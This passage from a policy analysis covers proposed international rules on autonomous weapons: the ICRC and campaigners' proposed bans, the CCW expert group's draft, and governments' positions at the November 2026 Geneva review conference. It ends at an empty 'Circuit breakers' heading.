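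The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains why the Red Cross wants more. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. To obey the law, they must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere it can go, for as long as it is active. This is impossible if nobody can understand, predict and explain how the weapon behaves, so the ICRC would ban such weapons. It mentions software that keeps learning after launch, and swarms whose collective behaviour a commander can predict only as a set of probabilities.

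The ban could be very broad. The ICRC lists weapons "which incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable, and the neural networks that recognise vehicles for Ukrainian drones are built with machine learning, even if they never change in flight. Nobody can fully explain why such a network labels one shape a tank and another a tractor, but engineers can measure how often it is wrong. If the treaty allowed good test results to count as an explanation, it would ban far fewer weapons.

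The proposed ban on targeting people covers any weapon that a person's presence can set off, and any weapon whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack. The ICRC doubts that any profile could capture what makes a person a lawful target. Surrender is especially hard for software to recognise. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means, with France and Belgium treating it as surrender and the United States and Canada as a request to talk. A civilian's legal protection from attack can also depend on motive. Someone who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps that protection, while someone who steals them for the enemy loses it during the theft.

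Using these weapons in large numbers could also break the rule against "no quarter", which forbids fighting so that nobody survives. A swarm that cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers will go on attacking them until none are left.

### Limits on the weapons that remain

An army could still use autonomous weapons against objects, but under the ICRC's full proposal it would have to:

- attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
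- limit the area and duration of each operation
- limit the number of attacks a weapon may make
- use the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- supervise them and be able to switch them off or, where that isn't feasible, fit a mechanism that destroys or disables them.

Limits on search area and time reduce the number of things a weapon might mistake for a target. Suppose the software would mistake one civilian vehicle per square kilometre per hour for a target. A drone that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes has about a one-in-six chance of meeting such a vehicle. Drones that search 100 square kilometres for two hours would meet about 200.

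The GGE's draft already contained several of these limits. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the draft's requirements for human control: a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks, a way to deactivate the weapon, and an assurance that only a person can change its mission. The draft did not include a rule keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether. The ICRC calls for such a rule in its position paper, but its August paper doesn't propose wording for one.

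The draft also no longer includes a rule that states refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed it on 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He left the subject to possible future negotiations. This is a serious gap, because much of the harm that the signatories of the 2015 open letter feared would come from buyers, and rules that cover only use do little to stop a government from selling to them.

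### What campaigners ask for

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants two prohibitions. Its *Our policies* calls for a ban on all systems that use sensors to target people, "even when used with human control". The coalition and the ICRC agree almost completely on this point.

For the other prohibition, the ICRC would ban weapons whose behavior people cannot predict, while Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as one whose search area nobody can limit. A simple drone that attacks every radar it finds until its fuel runs out might be predictable enough to avoid the ICRC's ban but still fall under Stop Killer Robots' ban. The practical difference is small because the ICRC would still restrict such a drone.

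For weapons it would not ban, Stop Killer Robots would require users to understand both the weapon and the place where they use it. It does not list permitted targets or rule out every place where civilians are present. This approach is more flexible than the ICRC's, but it gives an army more room to claim that its operators understood enough.

Human Rights Watch, which helped found the coalition, also wants the treaty to refer to human rights law. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) applies to armed conflict, so rules made under it might not stop a government from using drones against protesters. Human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and the ICRC doubts that a weapon triggered by a sensor could meet that standard. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also recommends deleting the word "lethal",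 which would extend the treaty to weapons that injure people or destroy property.

Neither group made these changes a condition for starting talks. Human Rights Watch said the changes "can wait for negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says one year of negotiation is enough, and that willing states should go ahead if others refuse.

### Three drones under the proposed rules

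The table shows how the proposals would apply to an interceptor that attacks only other drones, an FPV drone with terminal guidance, and two versions of a drone that searches a city. The column for the GGE's draft shows what states would have to do if they made the draft binding.

| Drone | Existing law | GGE's draft | ICRC's full proposal | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor that attacks only drones | Lawful if the harm to people below is not excessive | Lawful within limits | Lawful, but not where civilians are present | Lawful with meaningful human control |
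| FPV drone homing on a target its pilot marked | Lawful if the target is | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drone searching a city for any target, including people | Almost certainly unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful | Banned | Banned |
| Drone searching a city for tanks only | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack | Unlawful where civilians are present | Depends on human control |

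Interceptors are the easiest to justify, because an enemy attack drone is a weapon with no one on board. But the ICRC's rule about civilians, read literally, would forbid autonomous interceptors over Kyiv, where people need them most. Falling wreckage can kill people on the ground, though usually fewer than the drone would have killed by reaching its target. A treaty would need an exception for these interceptors.

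An interceptor might also fall outside the GGE's rules. The definition adopted in September, quoted by EJIL:Talk!, covers weapons that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and destroying an uncrewed drone usually kills no one.

Every proposal would still allow terminal guidance, even when the pilot marks a soldier, because the pilot has chosen the target. The rules would cover only drones that could switch to a similar target. A manufacturer could prevent switching by programming the drone to abandon the attack if it loses the original target, though this would waste some drones.

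Under a treaty, a drone that searches a city for anything it can attack would be illegal almost everywhere, but the ICRC thinks it mostly is already. Launching a weapon without knowing what might set it off is an indiscriminate attack, which existing law forbids. If Russia released drones over Kyiv to hit whatever building they found, it did so despite that law.

The proposals differ most over drones that hunt only tanks. If an army sent one into a city that enemy tanks had just entered, its commander could argue under existing law that few civilian vehicles resemble a tank and that the likely harm to bystanders was not excessive. The ICRC's rule would forbid its use in any district where people still lived.

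### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules say the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, indiscriminate weapons and excessive harm, whatever technology an army uses. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether each new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. Governments that ignore these rules may ignore new ones too.

The ICRC agrees that existing law forbids a great deal, and it derives most of its proposals from that law. But it argues that new rules are still needed because governments disagree about what the law requires. Lawyers disagree too. For example, the ICRC and Aurel Sari differ over whether an operator must finish checking targets before launching a drone, so one that searches for rocket launchers could be unlawful on one view and lawful on the other. General rules also leave each government to review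 its own weapons in private.

States have made specific rules for weapons that general law already covered. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them, an early version of the self-neutralising mechanism that the ICRC wants for drones. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) is even more technical. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and attack a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself.

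New law would help most when a government wants to obey the law but is unsure what it allows, or when a government can exploit that uncertainty. It would do much less to stop a government that knowingly attacks civilians.

### Precision and the lives of soldiers

Autonomous weapons can be more precise than the weapons they replace. A drone that finds a particular kind of vehicle may do less damage than a barrage of shells. The cluster munitions treaty lends this argument some support, because it exempts some weapons whose submunitions detect their own targets rather than scatter blindly. Autonomy can also keep pilots and infantry away from the front.

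Hitting a target precisely is different from judging whether to attack it. A drone may fly through the correct window and kill a person who was trying to surrender. The disagreement is mainly about using autonomous weapons against people. For objects such as tanks, good sensors solve most of the problem, and the ICRC would let armies use autonomous weapons against them.

Whether a ban on autonomous targeting of people would save civilians depends partly on what armies would use instead. Suppose that clearing a trench near a village kills five civilians on average with artillery, two with drones that hunt people by themselves and one with piloted drones. If the ban made the army return to piloted drones, one fewer civilian would die each time. If jamming made the army use artillery instead, three more would die. The ICRC points out that existing law may already require the army to choose a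 feasible weapon that lets a person intervene. That is a good reply to the concern that a ban would push armies back to artillery, but it is weaker where jamming stops piloted drones from working.

Saving soldiers' lives is a benefit, though it goes to the army that has the drones, and it might make leaders more willing to fight. A two-tier treaty would preserve much of this benefit, because armies could keep piloted drones, terminal guidance and autonomous attacks on military equipment.

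### The moral argument

Many supporters of a ban would object to machines that hunt people even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Stop Killer Robots says that such weapons "reduce people to objects" and so dehumanise soldiers as well as civilians. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, calling autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". He and the ICRC's president described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that we must not cross" in a joint appeal quoted in *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

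One objection to the proposed ban is that war already kills people anonymously. A gunner who shells a wood may never see who was in it. The ban would also leave some soldiers unprotected, since a drone that recognises tanks rather than faces still kills the crew. Defenders can reply that the gunner chose to shell that wood at that moment and can answer for the choice. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be held responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon.

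This reply works better against weapons that search a wide area than against a drone released over one trench for two minutes, because that drone's operator has chosen the place and time about as precisely as the gunner has. A ban on that drone as well has to rest on the belief that letting a sensor pick out a person to kill is wrong in itself. People who judge weapons only by their results will reject that belief, and better software would strengthen their case. But a lower error rate would not give anyone who holds the belief a reason to give it up.

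### Whether a country under attack can afford restraint

A country fighting for its survival may reject limits that seem reasonable in peacetime. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." He also calls it "nonsensical" to rely on a human in the loop, because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority.

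Ukraine has accepted some restraint nonetheless. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets at the last stage. It also says that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the rules may be narrow or easy to change. They don't seem to have prevented the test that the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described. By his account, ten quadcopters programmed to kill everything they detected flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago. Crews later inspected the area by drone and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

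A ban on targeting people would have forbidden that attack, but it would let Ukraine keep most of what it now relies on, including piloted drones, camera navigation and terminal guidance. Ukraine's interceptors could also stay in use if negotiators allowed them over cities. Hoskins's point about pressure on operators is a reason to set limits before launch, since a restricted search area still limits where the drone can look for targets even if the operator trusts the machine too much.

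The limits would hurt Ukraine more if Russia found a way to jam or shoot down Ukraine's piloted drones and used autonomous ones against infantry itself. Ukraine would then have to give up a useful weapon that its enemy kept. Few governments would accept losing ground to strengthen the taboo, though supporters can argue that even a one-sided ban would strengthen it. This risk is the best argument against asking Ukraine to accept limits first, but it is a weaker argument against a treaty that both countries joined, or against rules for countries at peace.

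### Checking what the software does

A government is more likely to obey a treaty if it can find out whether its rivals do. Paul Scharre pointed out in the interview with Rodriguez that outsiders can count aircraft, ships and tanks but can't easily measure a capability that lies in software. He worried that governments might misjudge each other's strength and go to war. Treaty inspectors would face the same difficulty, because two physically identical drones may be programmed with different rules about what they can attack.

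Some evidence is physical. A drone with no radio receiver and no optical fibre cannot take an order to stop, so an inspector who found one could at least ask how it disables itself. Other evidence is ambiguous, because software that recognises infantry may select people for attack or only highlight them on a pilot's screen. Limits on area and time may be a few lines in a settings file that a crew can change before each flight.

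Inspectors could instead ask armies to demonstrate their drones and keep records of each mission. This would work best among governments that wanted to reassure each other. A government that wanted to cheat could show the inspectors one version of the software and install another after they left.

Cheating would also be quick, because a country with millions of suitable drones might need only a software update. A country that broke a ban on chemical weapons would have to make and store the chemicals, which might give its rivals months of warning. A rival could respond to the drone update with its own, so the cheat's advantage might not last. But the rival would need software it had already tested, which a strict ban on development would forbid. Such a ban may therefore leave honest armies more exposed to cheats, but if negotiators banned only use, every army would be ready to break the ban.

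### Lasers, mines and chemical weapons

Some weapons bans have held without thorough inspections. In 1995, states prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC considers this one of the most successful bans, because states acted before any army had used such weapons widely. Armies gave up little, since they could keep lasers for attacking equipment. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed, because blinding lasers might have been unpopular anyway.

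Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people hope to repeat this. The ICRC says that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects, so a ban would mostly preserve existing practice. It renewed its call for a ban on 3 December in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). There may be little time left, because Ukrainian software already recognises infantry. Soldiers are also the main victims of piloted drones, so a ban would probably require armies to give up far more than they did with blinding lasers.

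Anti-personnel mines are the closest comparison, because a mine also attacks without a person choosing the victim. States agreed to restrict them in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, with requirements for fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. Most states thought this was still not enough and banned the mines in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal, and the ICRC wants to make a similar distinction for drones.

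The number of mine victims has fallen enormously since then, according to the ICRC. The ban succeeded even though the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have recently withdrawn, and Al-Monitor (2026) attributes this to Russian threats. These countries stayed in the ban until they expected to need mines against an enemy that had kept its own. Countries could leave a drone treaty for the same reason if Russia did not join. Most members have stayed in the mine ban, though, so it still protects people in countries that face no such threat.

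A ban can also work after armies have used a weapon, as it did with chemical weapons, which killed large numbers of people in the First World War. The 1993 convention bans them completely and requires inspections of chemical plants, and its members had destroyed all their declared stocks by 2023. It helped that gas is a poor weapon against troops with masks and protective clothing. The ban failed in Syria, whose government used chemical weapons against civilians even after joining the convention.

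Like chemical weapons, drones built to kill civilians indiscriminately are of little use to most armies. Most governments could therefore renounce them without losing much, though a few might still want them to terrorise a population. Drones that hunt soldiers would be useful in ordinary battles, so a ban on them would face the same pressure that drove five countries out of the mine treaty, and inspectors could not reliably tell whether the other side was obeying.

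### Scharre's case against a total ban

Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic because armies have strong military reasons to want them. He sees the appeal of a "speed limit" on war, to keep machines from fighting faster than people can follow, but doesn't know how anyone would apply one. No one has the authority to halt a battle the way stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast.

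He is probably right about a total ban, because it would cover the automatic guns that have protected ships since 1980, and few navies would switch those off. But neither the ICRC nor Stop Killer Robots proposes one. Blanchard complains in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the debate has stalled over whether to negotiate a binding treaty, and argues that governments need a more nuanced approach.

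Scharre's reasoning about incentives still applies to the narrower proposals, though more strongly to some than to others. Armies have little reason to want unpredictable weapons, which may attack their own troops. They can usually accept limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, which put some targets out of reach but also prevent accidents. The ban on targeting people would be the hardest to keep in a long war, because infantry are numerous and hard to hit, and an army short of pilots would be tempted to let its drones find and attack them on their own.

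## Where governments stand and what the talks have produced

### Why one country can stop the talks

Governments have discussed these rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a protocol to the convention for each kind of weapon, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the countries that join it. By May 2026, 111 countries had joined the laser protocol, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

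The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, whereas many other international bodies can settle a dispute by majority vote. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who writes that consensus in the CCW has gradually changed from an aspiration to "a requirement without which action is impossible".

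Every party has a veto, but it is most useful to governments that want no new rules, because the law stays as it is if the talks fail. A government that wants a treaty can veto a weak compromise, but then it gets nothing from the talks. Its only real threat is to negotiate a treaty somewhere else.

A country may have reason to block a protocol it dislikes, even though it can stay out of it. Other governments could use the protocol as a standard for judging that country's weapons, and the country's allies might join and then refuse to take part in operations that broke the rules.

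The best argument for consensus is that it keeps the military powers involved. Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that countries with advanced technology had to take part for any rules to be effective. If Japan joined a protocol that its neighbours Russia, China and North Korea ignored, it would limit its own weapons but not theirs.

### The talks from 2013 to 2025

The CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Their 2021 review conference failed to reach agreement after Russia and the United States objected, Amnesty International UK reported. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by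 the end of 2026. The parties instead gave the GGE three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By September 2025, 42 countries were calling the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The parties' annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group.

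### What the experts agreed in September 2026

According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, more than 70 countries were ready by March 2026 to negotiate on the basis of the draft, after a group of African states joined the call. The GGE adopted its final report in September. Before that, American and Russian negotiators had removed several safeguards from the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

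The final report gives an agreed definition and requires human responsibility for attacks. It also calls on states to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much. But the Red Cross complained that the experts could not agree on what to prohibit and had only restated general principles of the laws of war. 日本時事新聞 reports that a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but did not make it into the final text.

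### How many governments want a treaty

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Three weeks later, halfway through the review conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted only 98 supporters.

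The two figures do not mean that 65 governments changed their minds. All members of the United Nations can vote in the committee, but the CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 votes came from outside it. The committee also called for "an instrument", which could be non-binding, so a government that opposed a treaty could still vote yes.

The campaigners' count of 98 governments may overstate firm support for a binding instrument. Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, and a government open to talks has not promised to join the result. Support also shrinks as the demand becomes more specific.

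| Date | What governments supported | How many |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The GGE's draft as a basis for negotiations | 42 |
| March 2026 | The same | More than 70 |
| 22 October 2026 | A strict mandate to negotiate | 50 |
| 29 October 2026 | A UN resolution urging negotiation of an instrument | 163 |
| 18 November 2026 | Negotiating a binding instrument, or openness to it | 98 |
| The same week | A binding protocol within one year | About 12 |

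If all 98 states were parties to the CCW, they would make up about three quarters of the parties, enough to win a vote under almost any rule except consensus.

### What governments proposed in November

The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted to negotiate a protocol during 2027 and settle the remaining disagreements in those negotiations, without first discussing them all again. Most governments at first supported a slower proposal that gave negotiators until 2028. The United States offered a non-binding document on a five-year schedule.

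| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Main proposal before the conference | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument whose legal form is open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

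### The dispute over observers

Before delegates could discuss any of this, Russia objected to the rules for observers. The European Union (EU) has been an observer at CCW meetings since 1995, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia accused the EU of abusing its status "to politicise the discussion".

Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole observer session would have to stop. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States, Britain and Panama also objected.

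The week before the review conference, the dispute had stalled two smaller CCW meetings, one on mines and one on explosives left behind after wars. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they never formally reviewed how the convention was working, though that was the conference's purpose. They negotiated the mandate in private. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because the talks had excluded several countries that are not parties to the convention.

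Russia may have cared mainly about the European Union, or it may have used the observers to waste time. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that diplomats told The Guardian Russia was deliberately filibustering. Either way, the five-day conference lost much of the time it had for its main decision.

### The last night

The most detailed account of the bargaining comes from Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets around all the operative parts of the main proposal to mark them as disputed. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

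On Friday afternoon the delegates discussed a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what the term meant. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions to win over Russia and the United States. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, first "with the presumption of a protocol" and then without that presumption.

At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer committed states to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference ended shortly before five.

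Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the result. The Guardian's account, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, is more favorable to the Americans, whom diplomats described as looking for a path to consensus. Russia made the final objections, but the United States had also argued against binding rules, and nobody can know whether it would have accepted a mandate to negotiate them if Russia had dropped its objections.

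### The mandate

The parties told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should carry them out. The experts will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. They must then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

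The group will meet for ten days a year, starting with sessions on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and will report to the parties' meeting in 2028. Its 20 days over two years are fewer than the seven countries wanted for 2027 alone.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, told AFP that the process should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow with restrictions (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Switzerland called the result a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

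The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which required only elements of an instrument. The experts now have to write the instrument itself and, for the first time, say whether it should be binding. Supporters of a treaty therefore have a date on which other governments must answer them, but no better way to win their agreement, because any party can block the recommendation in the GGE and again when the report reaches the 2028 meeting.

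### The United States

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document immediately, without ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The point about revision is reasonable, since a treaty written around today's drones could soon be out of date. But governments can abandon a non-binding document as easily as revise it. The point about speed is weaker, because the American plan would have produced its first version at the end of 2029, two years after the seven countries' draft protocol. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 countries accept it, so the seven countries' protocol might have come into force first.

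The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but against the one in October 2026. It also joined Russia in opposing two related resolutions on AI in warfare and in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The next president will take office in January 2029, too late to change the American position at the 2028 meeting.

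The Pentagon sets its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service still treated the directive as current policy in April 2026. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Besides its loose standard of human judgement, it requires realistic tests of how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

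Some weapons are exempt from that review, including those that defend a ship or base against missiles while a crew supervises them. The deputy defence secretary can also waive it for an urgent military need. The directive shows that a military can impose some of the proposed safeguards on itself, such as testing. But the department can rewrite the directive at any time, and other governments cannot check whether the department follows it.

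### Russia

Russia says that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against national defence, according to Jurist. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, but "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different". Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said in November that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

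Russia's use of drones is consistent with its position. It uses drones that Ukraine says can choose targets on their own, and it may have let such drones choose which buildings to hit in Kyiv. A ban on unpredictable weapons would amount to direct criticism of these attacks, even if Russia never signed it.

### China, India and Israel

China's support for a treaty is weaker than it appears. According to The Guardian, China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. But it had abstained in the October vote, and in 2018 it had proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that covered almost no real weapon. While Russia and the United States are blocking a treaty, China can appear flexible without giving anything up. In September it accepted the GGE's broader definition, which will make it harder to return to the narrow one.

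India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It has called a binding treaty premature and wants to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto. It was not among the five opponents in October 2026. India also has a practical interest in these weapons, because it bought Israeli loitering munitions and used them against Pakistan in May 2025.

Israel opposes binding rules, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). In earlier talks it argued that autonomy could help armies obey the laws of war by making attacks more accurate. It has made and exported the radar-hunting Harpy for decades, so it has military and commercial reasons to resist limits. The Red Cross's proposals would still allow the Harpy in places without civilians.

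### Ukraine, the rest of Europe and the undecided

Ukraine was also among the governments open to a protocol. It depends heavily on drones, but the current proposals would let it keep most of them, and its own rules already require a person to verify targets. Supporting negotiations also carries little risk for Ukraine, since it could refuse to join a protocol that Russia rejected.

European governments are divided. The EU (2025) told the CCW's parties that the convention was the right forum and that it expected concrete results by the end of 2026. France, Germany and Italy were among the 50 countries that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays The Guardian. Yet The Guardian's report from the end of the conference lists France and Germany, along with Britain, among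 those that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may have wanted negotiations without committing to a binding result, or they may have retreated as the talks went on. Britain's position is clearer because it never backed the October call.

Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Japan says it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that work without any human involvement, but in 2024 it asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones. South Korea faces a hostile North Korea, which voted against the October resolution, and Turkey makes the Kargu-2. These governments may matter more than Russia to a treaty's future because they have modern arms industries and might still change their minds.

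The seven countries that led the push for a treaty argue that the laws of war weren't designed for decisions made by machines. Brazil's delegate told the conference that armies were already using these weapons and said, "We are late in developing these norms." None of the seven is a leading military power, so they would give up less under a treaty than the United States or Russia would. This explains why they haven't persuaded the governments that would have to give up the most, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

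### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters could negotiate a treaty without the countries that object. The landmine ban of 1997 and the cluster munitions ban of 2008 both began this way, after the CCW's parties failed to agree on a ban. In November, Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told The Guardian that governments can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. If they began in March 2027, they could finish by June 2028, before the GGE reports.

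The General Assembly offers another way, because it decides by majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, so a country that stays out at first may join later. The Security Council is much less promising, since Russia and the United States each have a formal veto. The president of the ICRC (2026) nevertheless spoke to the Council about human control three days after the Geneva conference ended.

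People have proposed a separate process before. After the talks failed in 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that some argued this might be the best opportunity in years. Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister called for a new law. Five years later, no separate negotiations have begun. Many supporters seem to care more about including the military powers in a treaty than about getting one soon, and the new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028.

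A treaty without those powers would do little about the war in Ukraine, because it would not bind Russia. It also would not control the main source of drone parts unless China joined. But it could stop members' companies from selling autonomous weapons to armed groups and repressive governments. If it drew on human rights law, as Human Rights Watch wants, it could also restrain members' own police.

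The treaty might also influence countries that don't join. The landmine ban succeeded without the largest military powers, but armies had other ways to defend a position, and few expected to lose a war for lack of mines. Autonomous drones may become much harder to do without. A treaty among willing countries therefore seems worth having mainly for its effect on sales, policing and countries at peace. It would be a poor substitute for an agreement between rivals preparing to fight each other.

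### Voluntary promises

Governments can also make promises that are not legally binding. The Netherlands started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kenya will host the next one in April 2027, according to Just Security. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The summits have had trouble keeping the support of the countries that matter most. China, Israel, Russia and the United States all stayed out of the 2026 declaration. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, as saying governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government wants responsible limits but fears that a less careful enemy would exploit them. If even a declaration without legal force raises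 this fear, making an agreement non-binding will not be enough to bring in the major powers.

At separate United Nations talks on military AI in 2026, governments discussed exchanging information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but they reached no consensus, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Exchanging information is probably easier to start, because an army can describe how it tests its weapons without giving any up.

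### What Trump and Xi said

During the Geneva conference, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks in Shenzhen. American delegates told the conference that the two leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

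US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

"Involved" is a weak word, since a person who chooses a search area and launches a drone is involved in what it does. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken its promise. Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a firmer understanding in November 2024, when both governments announced that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers few decisions, and neither country was openly trying to automate them.

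A channel for reporting AI incidents may prove more useful. The United States announced one, along with a dialogue with China on AI, after a summit in September 2026. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship by mistake, the United States could use the channel to say so within minutes and offer evidence. China might not believe it, but the two governments would at least be talking before either retaliated. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1972, agreeing on rules and signals to keep their warships from colliding or appearing to attack each other.

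### Circuit breakers

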